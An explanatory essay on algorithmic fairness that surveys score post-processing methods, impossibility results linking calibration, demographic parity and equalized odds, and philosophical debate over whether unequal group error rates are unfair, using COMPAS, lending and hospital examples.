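In a test that predicted income and compared racial groups, the average gap in true positive rates fell from 0.219 to 0.025 with $\lambda$ at about 0.73. The largest gap at any threshold fell from 0.430 to 0.068. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people, dropped only from 0.834 to 0.816. This is a much better trade-off than Chen and Wu's, although the datasets differ and AUC is not the same measure as accuracy.

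The method helped less on a similar task with gender as the group. The average true positive gap started at only 0.065 and fell to 0.014, while the figure for equalized odds barely changed, from 0.035 to 0.032. The equalized odds figure can also hide differences between groups because it compares the sum of each group's false positive and false negative rates. If one group has more false positives and correspondingly fewer false negatives, the figure can show no gap.

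Whether repair works well for true positive rates depends on the data. In the two-group example, full repair is the best choice, but it only lowers the average true positive gap from about 17 points to 7. At a cut-off of 0.5, the true positive rates stay at 60% and 75% because the repair moves no one across it.

### Newer ways to adjust the scores

*FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024) aims at equalized odds directly. It requires the groups' ROC curves to stay within a chosen distance of each other along their whole length. Adjusting finished scores cannot raise a ROC curve, so the method lowers the better one by sometimes replacing the decision about a person with an automatic yes or no. Vummintala and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this loses as little AUC as possible. The loss can still be large. Making the curves identical in the two-group example would cut group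 2's AUC from 0.83 to 0.63. As with ABROCA, curves that match under the formal definition do not guarantee equal rates at a common threshold.

*FairPOT* (2025) offers another compromise. Geometric repair moves every score part of the way, whereas FairPOT sorts one group's scores from high to low and moves only a chosen fraction of them. According to the paper, moving all of them hurts accuracy because, when a disadvantaged group's scores rise, some of its members without the outcome rank above people in the other group who have it.

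Developers may be able to train an ordinary regression to predict well and equalize the groups' output distributions afterwards, without a specially trained model. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that, in a range of settings, adjusting the output of a good ordinary regression achieves the best worst-case error possible under demographic parity.

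That route depends on knowing each person's group. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) applies this kind of adjustment to face-analysis software, grouping people by skin tone, and reports less dependence between predictions and skin tone for a small loss of accuracy. The system had access to skin tone in that industrial setting, but Title VII forbids American employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

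### Why calibration has to go

Averaging a calibrated score over everyone in group $a$ gives

$$E[S \mid A = a] = E\big[P(Y = 1 \mid S, A = a) \mid A = a\big] = P(Y = 1 \mid A = a) = p_a.$$

Demographic parity at every threshold requires the groups to have identical score distributions, and therefore identical average scores. A calibrated score's average in each group is that group's base rate, so calibrated scores can satisfy parity at every threshold only if the base rates are equal.

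The argument also gives a lower bound on the average gap in positive rates across thresholds. This average is never smaller than the gap in mean scores, which for calibrated scores equals the difference in base rates, $|p_1 - p_2|$. With Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, any score calibrated for both groups has an average gap of at least 12 percentage points, whichever features and model the developer chooses.

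Repair removes the gap by making the scores inaccurate. If the two earlier groups, with risks from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 0.8, are equally large, full repair adds 0.1 to every score in the first group and subtracts 0.1 from every score in the second. Both groups then have an average score of 0.5, although their base rates are 40% and 60%.

Equalized odds at every threshold also requires equal base rates if the scores are calibrated and imperfect, for the reason given earlier. When the base rates differ, the same score has to mean a different risk in each group. Let $L(s)$ be the density of people with the outcome at score $s$ divided by the density of people without it. If equalized odds holds at every threshold, $L(s)$ is the same in both groups. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the outcome for someone in group $a$ with that score:

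$$\frac{P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a)}{P(Y = 0 \mid S = s, A = a)} = \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a}\, L(s).$$

For example, with Broward County's base rates and $L(s) = 1.5$, the same score would mean a 61% risk for a black defendant and a 49% risk for a white one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had already proved the conflict from a much weaker demand. They ask only that people without the outcome have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and that people with it have the same average score $y$. Because a calibrated score averages $p_a$,

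$$(1 - p_a)x + p_a y = p_a, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a}(1 - y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, either the base rates are equal or $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. Equalized odds at every threshold would give both groups the same score distribution within each outcome class, and therefore the same averages, $x$ and $y$. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can nearly satisfy all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

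A developer who seeks parity only at the threshold in use still faces a version of the conflict, because of Chouldechova's identity.

When base rates are equal, scores can be calibrated and satisfy parity at every threshold, but achieving both can still make them less informative. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that one could give everybody the base rate as their score, which would be calibrated and equal across groups but useless. In the two-group example, a developer could do better by leaving group 1's scores alone and pooling high-risk and low-risk members of group 2 until their scores were also calibrated and spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Demographic parity and equalized odds would then hold at every threshold, but group 2's AUC would fall from 0.83 to 0.63. Geometric repair instead preserves the ranking within each group and gives up calibration, so a repaired score of 0.75 corresponds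 to a risk of 0.64 in one group and 0.86 in the other.

Equal precision is no easier to get from calibrated scores. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) note that if scores already satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, applying one threshold to both groups preserves that property, but even perfectly calibrated scores generally give unequal precision after thresholding. They compute the most accurate decision rule for which people who get a yes have the same average risk in both groups, as do people who get a no. The rule uses each person's group and some randomization. Because it produces final decisions, the cut-off can't be moved later.

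### Decision-makers who can see the group

All these guarantees assume that the decision-maker uses only the score. In *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, Morgan and Pass (2019) study a decision-maker, such as a judge, who sees both the score and the person's group and cares only about the true outcome. If the scores satisfy equalized odds, any decision based on them alone does too. Morgan and Pass ask whether the judge has a reason to use the group as well.

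The score discussed earlier means a 61% risk for a black defendant and a 49% risk for a white one. Suppose a risky action is worth 1 if the defendant has the outcome and 0 otherwise, while a safe action is always worth 0.55. The judge does best by taking the risky action for black defendants and the safe one for white defendants. Always taking the risky action loses an average of 0.06 per white defendant, and always taking the safe one loses an average of 0.06 per black defendant. Choosing by coin toss loses an average of 0.03 per defendant in either group. Morgan and Pass use a similar game in their proof, and there too the best policy that ignores the group is a coin toss.

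Their theorem also covers approximate fairness. Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are close, no classifier can come near equalized odds and also leave the decision-maker almost nothing to gain from using group membership. The guaranteed gain may be small. With Broward County's base rates, if the two groups' chances of receiving each score, given the outcome, are within 6% of each other, the theorem implies only that using race would yield a gain of more than about 1% in some decision. The actual gain can be larger, as it is in the example.

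Kleinberg and colleagues likewise argue that scores that are not calibrated within groups give a decision-maker "a clear incentive" to treat people with the same score differently. A judge or loan officer who learns what the adjusted scores mean for each group could undo the adjustment, and an audit of the scores alone would not detect it. Parity at every threshold is therefore safest where software applies the cut-off automatically.

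### Choosing the threshold first

A developer who knows the cut-off can avoid most of this burden. The training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* takes the cut-off from the costs of the two kinds of error or from a regulation, and otherwise chooses it with a preliminary model, then holds it fixed during training. The fairness penalty uses a smoothed version of the yes-or-no decision, so it acts mainly on people with scores near the cut-off, for whom the decision could change. Chen and Wu's penalties act on scores across the whole range, including those that no plausible cut-off would separate.

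In the earlier threshold sweep, the researchers also measured the retrained models' log-loss, which is lower when predicted probabilities fit the outcomes better. On Adult, it stayed between 0.336 and 0.338, compared with about 0.334 without a fairness penalty. On COMPAS, it ranged from 0.615 to 0.643, compared with about 0.613. These increases look small beside the 11 points of accuracy that Chen and Wu lost by enforcing demographic parity, but the comparison is rough because this method targets true positive rates and counts only disparities too large to attribute to chance.

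Retraining doesn't guarantee a useful model at the new threshold. On COMPAS at a cut-off of 0.3, the measured disparity fell by 0.089, but accuracy was 50%, because the model gave almost everyone the same decision. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* found a similar problem in face recognition, where raising the threshold narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups while accuracy in the worst-off group fell sharply. An audit after a threshold change therefore has to report each group's rates as well as the gap between them.

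This approach suits a court or hospital that sets its own cut-off and rarely changes it. Each change requires a new audit and perhaps a new model. Vummintala and colleagues developed their one-time adjustment because retraining is expensive. A company that sells one score to hundreds of lenders cannot retrain it for each of them. It could still leave the scores calibrated and publish group rates at many cut-offs, so that each lender can see the gap a threshold would produce before adopting it.

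## Whether unequal group rates are unfair

A lender that finds a 15-point gap between its group rates still has to decide whether it has wronged anybody, and it can't settle that by calculating how thresholds affect the gap. Philosophers began to study the question seriously around 2020. Several rejected equal rates as a requirement of fairness, though their arguments allow more comparison between groups than one might expect.

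### Does it matter that the verdict moves with the cut-off?

In the two-group example, a lender can appear to favour either group, depending on where it puts the cut-off. Suppose a bank scores applicants on their chance of repaying. It moves its cut-off from 0.5, where the groups' positive rates are equal, to 0.6, where they are not, only because its borrowing costs have risen. The bank has learned nothing new about any applicant, and its attitude to the two groups has not changed. A critic can fairly ask whether demographic parity measures anything here other than the bank's borrowing costs.

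This proves less than it seems to, because the result of any pass-or-fail test, including exact equality, changes at some point. The gap between the groups' rates changes smoothly. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.51 opens a gap of 1.5 percentage points, and a regulator who tolerated a gap of five points would not react until the cut-off passed 0.533. Raising the cut-off also denies loans to real people, most of them in group 1. Everyone in group 1 gets a loan at a cut-off of 0.3 and no one in the group gets one at 0.7, and it would be odd if a standard of fairness had to treat those policies alike.

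Calibration does not change with the cut-off, but only because it is defined on scores rather than decisions. In the earlier example, where the two groups' scores lie on either side of 0.51, a cut-off of 0.51 approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) makes the general point that applying a threshold to calibrated scores can enlarge a disparity without limit.

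Equal group rates can hold at one threshold and vanish at another, but this alone does not show that parity is a poor criterion of fairness. That conclusion also requires the premise that fairness depends only on the standard applied to applicants, not on how the loans end up distributed. Anyone who accepts that premise has already rejected demographic parity.

The complaint has more force when nobody has made a decision. If a vendor sells one score to a hundred lenders, each with its own cut-off, the auditor chooses the cut-off for the audit. COMPAS was a similar case. Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that the tool itself does not use the two categories into which ProPublica sorted its scores. The false positive rates of 45% and 23% therefore describe a rule that ProPublica constructed and that courts did not necessarily follow.

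### Coins in two rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives the best-known argument against equal rates. In its example, each person in a population receives a coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, Hedden's predictor uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads whenever it exceeds 0.5. No predictor could be expected to do better, and this one does not use the room.

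| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |

Room B resembles group 1 in the two-group example. Its members are near the middle of the scale, where any predictor makes more mistakes. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and the predictions for these forty people violate all of them except calibration. If the predictor is fair, none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. Unequal base rates can't explain the violations, since half the coins land heads in both rooms.

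Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves the share of people for whom the predictor calls heads at 60% in room A but lowers it from 100% to zero in room B. The predictor reads the same labels in the same way at every cut-off, so if it is fair at 0.5, it is hard to see how another cut-off could make it unfair to either room.

The argument is limited in two ways. First, Hedden asks only whether the predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group, so the argument doesn't answer someone who thinks fairness is also owed to groups as such. Second, the groups in the argument are rooms, which have no history. Hedden grants that race and gender shape people's lives and features, while a room does nothing to a coin, but replies that a single case of a fair predictor violating a criterion shows that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. That is logically right, but equal rates might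 still be necessary in a narrower class of cases that includes most of the systems people worry about.

### People who are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) try to define such a class. Tossing a coin a thousand times reveals its bias, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of COMPAS had to use other defendants' records. The paper's example is a car insurer that can choose between two models. One sets a customer's premium from the customer's own driving record. The other sets it from the accidents of many people, including some of similar age and the same sex, so the customer pays for what strangers did.

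Many moral philosophers think people have a right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. For example, an emergency doctor should use group statistics if they will save the patient. Viganò and colleagues suggest that predictions from other people's data always infringe this right somewhat, and so need a justification. The good the predictions do may justify them, but perhaps only if the harm of mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equalized odds could be what proportionality requires. They claim only that the coin example doesn't rule this out.

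If the unfairness lies in judging people by what others did, equalizing error rates does not correct it. Equal error rates generally require separate thresholds, so a person's result depends on their group as well as on strangers' records. Under the randomized method of Hardt and colleagues, a coin toss would decide the result for 775 of the 1,000 people in group 2, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as individuals. A defender of parity would have to argue that the unfairness is unavoidable and that parity shares out the burden, and would then need a separate reason for sharing it by group error rate rather than in some other way.

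Hedden also has a second case, which doesn't involve coins. A calibrated predictor of any behaviour, possibly trained on other people's records, scores people who are assigned at random to two rooms. The group rates may differ between the rooms, yet nobody is worse off because of their room. This case covers the predictions that Viganò and colleagues have in mind, but random assignment seldom produces large gaps. With 1,000 people in each room, the positive rates would differ by more than about four percentage points only one time in twenty. The gaps between black and white defendants in Broward County are far larger and must have causes other than chance, such as policing, schools or poverty. The case therefore shows that a gap can arise without unfairness, but gives no reason to think that a large, persistent gap between races usually does.

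### A complaint about a grade

Long criticizes a narrower demand, that false positive rates be equal. A teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and one in five of the Bs in each section is a mistake. So two of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 wrongly get a B, a false positive rate of 10%, while four of the 10 in section 2 do, a rate of 40%. Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in section 2 as in section 1.

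Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish to have been in section 1, because a B there would have had the same one-in-five chance of being wrong. Long argues from this that a higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, so they have no complaint that the procedure is unfair to their group. If no member has such a complaint, Long concludes, the procedure isn't unfair to the group. Filbert can still object that the grade is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this a non-comparative complaint, because it does not depend on how anyone else fared.

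In Long's example, the teacher's A grades are right 90% of the time in section 1 but only 60% of the time in section 2, a difference Long does not discuss. Students in section 2 therefore do have a grievance, because their grading is worse. Making A grades right 90% of the time in both sections fixes this problem with the example. The teacher then has to give about 24 Bs in section 2, and the false positive rate there rises from 40% to 49%. This strengthens Long's point, because making each grade mean the same thing in both sections has widened the gap in false positive rates.

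Whether Filbert has a reason to prefer section 1 depends on how the teacher grades. If the teacher considers only the paper, it would get the same grade in either section, and the higher rate means only that section 2's A papers look more like B papers. If the teacher knows that section 2 is usually weaker and marks its doubtful papers down, Filbert's paper might well have earned an A in section 1. Both teachers could produce the same table, so we can't tell from the table which one Filbert has. Long's first step holds for the teacher who ignores the section but looks doubtful for the one who uses it. That is awkward because a score sometimes has to use group membership to be calibrated.

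Long also explains why equal false positive rates seem obviously right. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know exactly who is short enough to go, 50 men and 100 women, and have to leave out 30 of them. Each should have a 20% chance of missing the trip, and giving the men a higher chance would be unfair. The false positive rate looks like the same ratio. But organisers who can only estimate heights don't know who is short enough, so they can't distribute the chances among those people. They can equalise the rates only by holding men and women with the same estimated height to different standards.

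In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Spanning helps people who gave up equalized odds only because it clashed with calibration. It does not answer Hedden, whose predictor violates equalized odds even though the base rates are equal, or Long, who denies that equal false positive rates are worth wanting.

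### Helping a group by raising its bar

Suppose a city gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. If black defendants have the higher false positive rate, equalizing the rates means requiring them to have a higher risk score than others to get the money. Long thinks that one reason the demand for equal rates has seemed attractive is that it happened to favour the disadvantaged group in the COMPAS dispute.

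Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a real case with the same structure. A hospital programme gives extra care to patients with complex needs, and in their 2023 paper they suppose that it has about 1,000 places for some 43,000 white and 5,600 black patients. If the programme enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, it would take in 205 black patients, and 758 of all those enrolled would be high-cost. If it instead equalized false negative rates while enrolling as many high-cost patients as possible, it would take in 113 black patients and 747 high-cost ones. The constraint nearly halves the number of black patients enrolled, and the programme also reaches slightly fewer high-cost patients.

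This is not a general rule either. Among women aged 25 to 34 in the same data, black patients had the lower medical costs, and equal error rates would have enrolled more of them. A common threshold does not always give the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate, although Long writes as if it does. If 60% of a group have a risk of 0.95 and the rest a risk of 0.05, its base rate is 59%, but its false positive rate at a cut-off of 0.5 is only 7%. Group 1 in the two-group example has a lower base rate, 50%, but a higher false positive rate, 40%. Which group gains from parity depends on the shapes of the distributions, so someone who supports parity to help a particular group has to check that it would.

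The case for equal outcomes, unlike the case for equal error rates, is based on past disadvantage. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, retell Lyndon Johnson's story of a race in which one runner's legs are shackled. When the judges stop the race, he has covered ten yards and his rival fifty. Removing the shackles and resuming the race would leave him forty yards behind. Similarly, if poverty and discrimination have held some students back, even a perfect forecast of their grades may be a bad guide to whom a college should admit.

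That is a serious reason to depart from a common threshold, though it isn't obviously a reason for demographic parity. The extra places go to the members of the group closest to the cut-off, who may well be the ones who were held back least. Hedden would rather make amends by other means, and compares the choice to a congestion charge that is hard on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, which would weaken the charge, or keep the charge and cut their taxes. But Hedden admits that the tax cut may be politically impossible, and that a company selling a risk score can't enact reparations. Changing the algorithm may then be the best available option.

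### Definition, constraint or warning sign

An auditor who declares a system unfair because its group rates are unequal treats parity as necessary for fairness, while a developer who calls a model fair because it was trained under a parity constraint treats parity as sufficient. Computer scientists often call such criteria definitions of fairness, which would make them both necessary and sufficient. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* (forthcoming in *Ergo*), Fleisher argues that meeting or violating a criterion is at most evidence of whether a system is fair, and that the weight of this evidence depends on what else one knows about the system. On this view, the criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, so they do not define it.

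The coin example shows that parity isn't necessary for fairness, so it can't serve as a definition. Parity isn't sufficient either. A bank that lends to the half of group 2 most likely to repay and to a random half of group 1 satisfies demographic parity, but it is unfair to everyone in group 1 who would have repaid. Parity can still be defended as a practical constraint, much like a speed limit. Driving at 31 miles an hour isn't inherently wrong, but a rule that officials can check may do more good than a better one that they can't. This defence needs evidence that requiring parity usually helps, and the care programme shows that it sometimes hurts.

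Hellman (2020) had already proposed a version of the evidential view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. Hellman compares groups by the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and holds that a difference does not amount to unfairness but gives important reasons to suspect it. As Hedden reconstructs the reasoning, a fair system should give each kind of error the same relative weight in every group. It would be troubling if a court erred on the side of caution with one group and leniency with another. ProPublica's figures appear to show this pattern, since the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

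The two-group example shows that this signal can mislead. At a threshold of 0.5, the ratio is 1 in both groups, so it gives no reason to suspect unfairness. At 0.6 it is 0.26 in group 1 and 0.44 in group 2, and at 0.4 it is 3.9 and 2.25. Judging by the ratio, group 1 seems to be treated harshly at one of these last two thresholds and leniently at the other, even though all three thresholds give the two kinds of error the same relative weight in both groups.

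A common threshold almost always produces unequal rates, so a gap alone does little to distinguish a fair decision-maker from an unfair one. A gap that differs in size from the one a common threshold would produce is stronger evidence of unfairness. In the two-group example, a court that applied a threshold of 0.5 to everyone would have false positive rates of 40% and 25%. An auditor who expected those figures and found 55% and 25% would have good reason to investigate. But to know what to expect, the auditor needs each group's risk distribution, and usually has to estimate it from the same records that are under suspicion.

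### What one believes about the records

Corbett-Davies and Goel's alternative, a common threshold on risk, is also open to objections, and its defenders concede many of them. The most familiar is that a court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its data show only whom the police arrested.

In a hypothetical city, defendants from the north side have arrest risks spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, and those from the south side have arrest risks spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. These risks could have arisen in at least two ways. In one, both groups offend at the same rates, with offending risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the police arrest 80% of offenders on the north side and 50% on the south side. In the other, the police catch every offender, and southerners offend less. No statistic computed from the arrest records can distinguish the two. The table gives the offending risk above which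 the court detains people under three policies, all of which set the northern cut-off at an arrest risk of 0.4.

| Policy and southern cut-off on arrest risk | If policing is unequal, north and south | If the records are accurate, north and south |
|---|---|---|
| Common threshold: 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Equal false positive rates: 0.29 | 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.40 and 0.29 |
| Demographic parity: 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.25 |

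If policing is unequal, the common threshold treats northerners much more harshly than southerners, and demographic parity corrects this. If the records are accurate, the common threshold treats both groups equally, and demographic parity detains southerners whose risk is well below that of northerners it releases. Equalising false positive rates, as measured in the records, gives a result between those of the other two rules and is wrong in both cases.

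Yeom and Tschantz built a theory around this kind of dependence. Following earlier work by Friedler and colleagues, they separate what one wants to predict (offending) from what one observes (arrest), and call an assumption about the link a worldview. On one worldview, "We're All Equal", the groups don't differ in what matters, whatever the records show. On the other, the records can be taken at face value. They then ask when a model amplifies disparity, meaning that its positive rates differ by more than the groups really do. If everyone is equal, avoiding this requires demographic parity. If the records are accurate, it is enough to satisfy equalized odds, because with equal true and false positive rates

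$$P_1 - P_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

and the last factor is never larger than 1 in size. The positive rates therefore cannot differ by more than the base rates.

A common threshold doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier pair of groups, with risks from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 0.8, the base rates are 20 points apart, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the positive rates are 50 points apart. Yeom and Tschantz count this against calibration, but it isn't clear why a gap in decisions should match a gap in averages. Whenever the bank accepts one applicant and refuses another, the one it accepts was more likely to repay. To bring the gap down to 20 points, it would have to accept some applicants who were less likely to repay than others it refused. Yeom and Tschantz treat amplification as a reason to investigate, and think that an algorithm designed to remove it would be "treating the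 symptom rather than the cause". They don't expect either worldview to be literally true, and they define a family of intermediate ones, with a parameter for how biased the records are.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that arrest data can overstate the risk of minority defendants. They say this problem has no easy solution, and they deny that parity solves it. The table supports their view. Demographic parity makes exactly the right correction for unequal policing, but only because the example assumes that the groups offend equally. The size of the adjustment depends on the shape of the recorded distributions, and it would be the same if unequal policing had played no part in producing them.

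They would rather change what the model predicts. American police arrest black and Hispanic drug users more often than white ones for the same conduct, whereas the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences is close to what victims report. A model that predicts violent rearrest should therefore be less affected by bias in arrests. The care programme had a similar fault. Among patients with the same predicted costs, black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care and so incurred lower costs. Predicting illness instead of spending addresses that directly. Such outside evidence also provides some basis for choosing a worldview, though for many kinds of record nobody has collected any.

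### Risk depends on what the decision-maker knows

Even with perfect outcome data, people are "equally risky" only relative to the features used to estimate their risk. Group 1's risks may run only from 0.3 to 0.7 because its members really are alike, or because the bank kept poor records on them. With better data, their risks might turn out to range from 0 to 1, like group 2's, and 300 of them would then qualify at a cut-off of 0.7. With its current data, the bank rejects all 1,000. Even though it applies one threshold to calibrated scores, it may be rejecting creditworthy people because it collected too little information about them.

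Poor records don't always hurt the people they describe. At a cut-off of 0.3, everyone in group 1 gets a loan because the records are poor, and 300 of them would be refused if the records were better. Roughly speaking, when a lender can't tell a group's members apart, a strict threshold denies loans to the good risks among them, while a lenient one lets the bad risks borrow too.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how a bank could use calibrated scores to discriminate on purpose. It could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history, in order to refuse nearly all black applicants in the poorer districts. The scores would be calibrated as long as black and white residents of each district default equally often. This is close to the old and illegal practice of redlining, and it is why the later paper treats calibration as necessary but far from sufficient. Leaving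 out a protected characteristic can also do harm. A score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending, so using one cut-off for everyone in effect holds women to a stricter standard.

One proposed remedy is to use all the information available, sometimes including group membership. Many people think fairness requires ignoring group membership, but Hedden gives an example where this conflicts with calibration. Everyone in room A has a coin with a bias of 0.1, everyone in room B has one with a bias of 0.3, and the coins are unlabelled. The only way to make calibrated predictions is to judge people by their room. Hedden would keep calibration and drop the requirement to ignore group membership. Hellman thinks American law restricts the use of such characteristics less than developers assume.

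For this objection, error rates are more useful than their critics allow. At a cut-off of 0.5, the true positive rate is 60% for group 1 and 75% for group 2 because the bank knows less about group 1. A calibration check would not reveal this problem. Equalizing the rates wouldn't help the bank recognize good borrowers, but comparing them could show where it needs better data. Hellman notes that more accurate predictions would also reduce the disparity she measures. However, better data cost money, and none of the formulas can determine how much a bank owes to applicants it can't yet assess accurately.

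### Whose costs set the threshold

A common threshold treats people's interests equally only if mistakes cost them all the same. Long gives the general formula. If TP, FP, TN and FN now stand for the value of each of the four results, a positive decision is better than a negative one when the risk exceeds

$$t^* = \frac{\text{TN} - \text{FP}}{(\text{TN} - \text{FP}) + (\text{TP} - \text{FN})}.$$

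If needlessly detaining someone is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the threshold should be 0.5. If needless detention does twice as much harm to members of group 1, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs, their threshold should be two-thirds. The court would then detain 8% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Giving equal weight to everyone's interests therefore leads to a 42-point gap in detention rates, whereas a single cut-off gave exact demographic parity.

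Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and their communities, and that this might justify a higher threshold for them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow that the harm a decision does can differ between people, and their argument that equally risky people should face the same threshold is easily adapted to say that each person should get the decision that is best given their own risk and the harm involved in their case. Parity ignores both, but the adapted argument no longer defends one cut-off for everybody, and somebody has to decide which differences in harm may count. Long asks, for instance, whether a court may be readier to detain irritating people because fewer friends will miss them.

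Long also concedes that a group's false positive rate can affect how much harm each error does. Where a community has a high rate, many of its harmless members are in jail at once, and each further needless detention may do more damage than it would elsewhere. Employers and neighbours may also start to draw conclusions about the whole group. Since the right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, one can't always work out the threshold before looking at the rates, though this isn't an argument for making the rates equal.

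Effects on third parties raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse class may benefit every student in it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that such considerations can justify group-specific thresholds. They object that requiring parity means choosing one particular pair of thresholds for reasons unrelated to its effects on wealth or diversity. They think a college should set out the possible trade-offs between academic preparation and diversity and argue about which to choose. Their results also show that when places are limited, a policy that satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates can sometimes be efficient, meaning that no alternative does better on both goals. A college might then reasonably choose it, but would still need to explain why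 it preferred that policy to other efficient ones.

### One threshold still divides the errors

A common threshold is not simply the neutral alternative to parity, because someone has to choose where to set it. Suppose the two groups in the example each contain 1,000 defendants, and a court detains everyone above the cut-off.

| Common threshold | Needlessly detained, groups 1 and 2 | Released and reoffend, groups 1 and 2 |
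|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 338 and 180 | 88 and 80 |
| 0.5 | 200 and 125 | 200 and 125 |
| 0.6 | 88 and 80 | 338 and 180 |
| 0.7 | 0 and 45 | 500 and 245 |

Group 1 suffers about two-thirds of the needless detentions at 0.4 and none at 0.7. If its members mostly live near one another, its neighbourhoods also bear most of the new crime at 0.7. Each row uses the same cut-off for both groups, so neither is favoured on the evidence about any individual, but the division of harm between them changes from row to row. A judge who wanted to spare group 1's defendants, or to expose group 1's neighbourhoods to more crime, could argue for 0.7 without mentioning either group.

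Thresholds usually reflect what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. For a bank, the best cut-off is the one that earns it the most, regardless of how a refusal affects the applicant. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness share this perspective because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Kasy would study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between groups and within them. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, also wants to look beyond the single decision, to the social inequalities around it and the severity of its consequences. In 2016, Corbett-Davies and his co-writers suggested electronic monitoring in place of jail. This would reduce the harm in the table's middle column at any threshold.

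A court could guard against the scheming judge by deciding how much weight to give each kind of error before anyone computes the group rates. But it would then be deciding without knowing that its threshold puts nearly all the needless detentions on one group, and in Kasy's view that is among the first things it ought to know.
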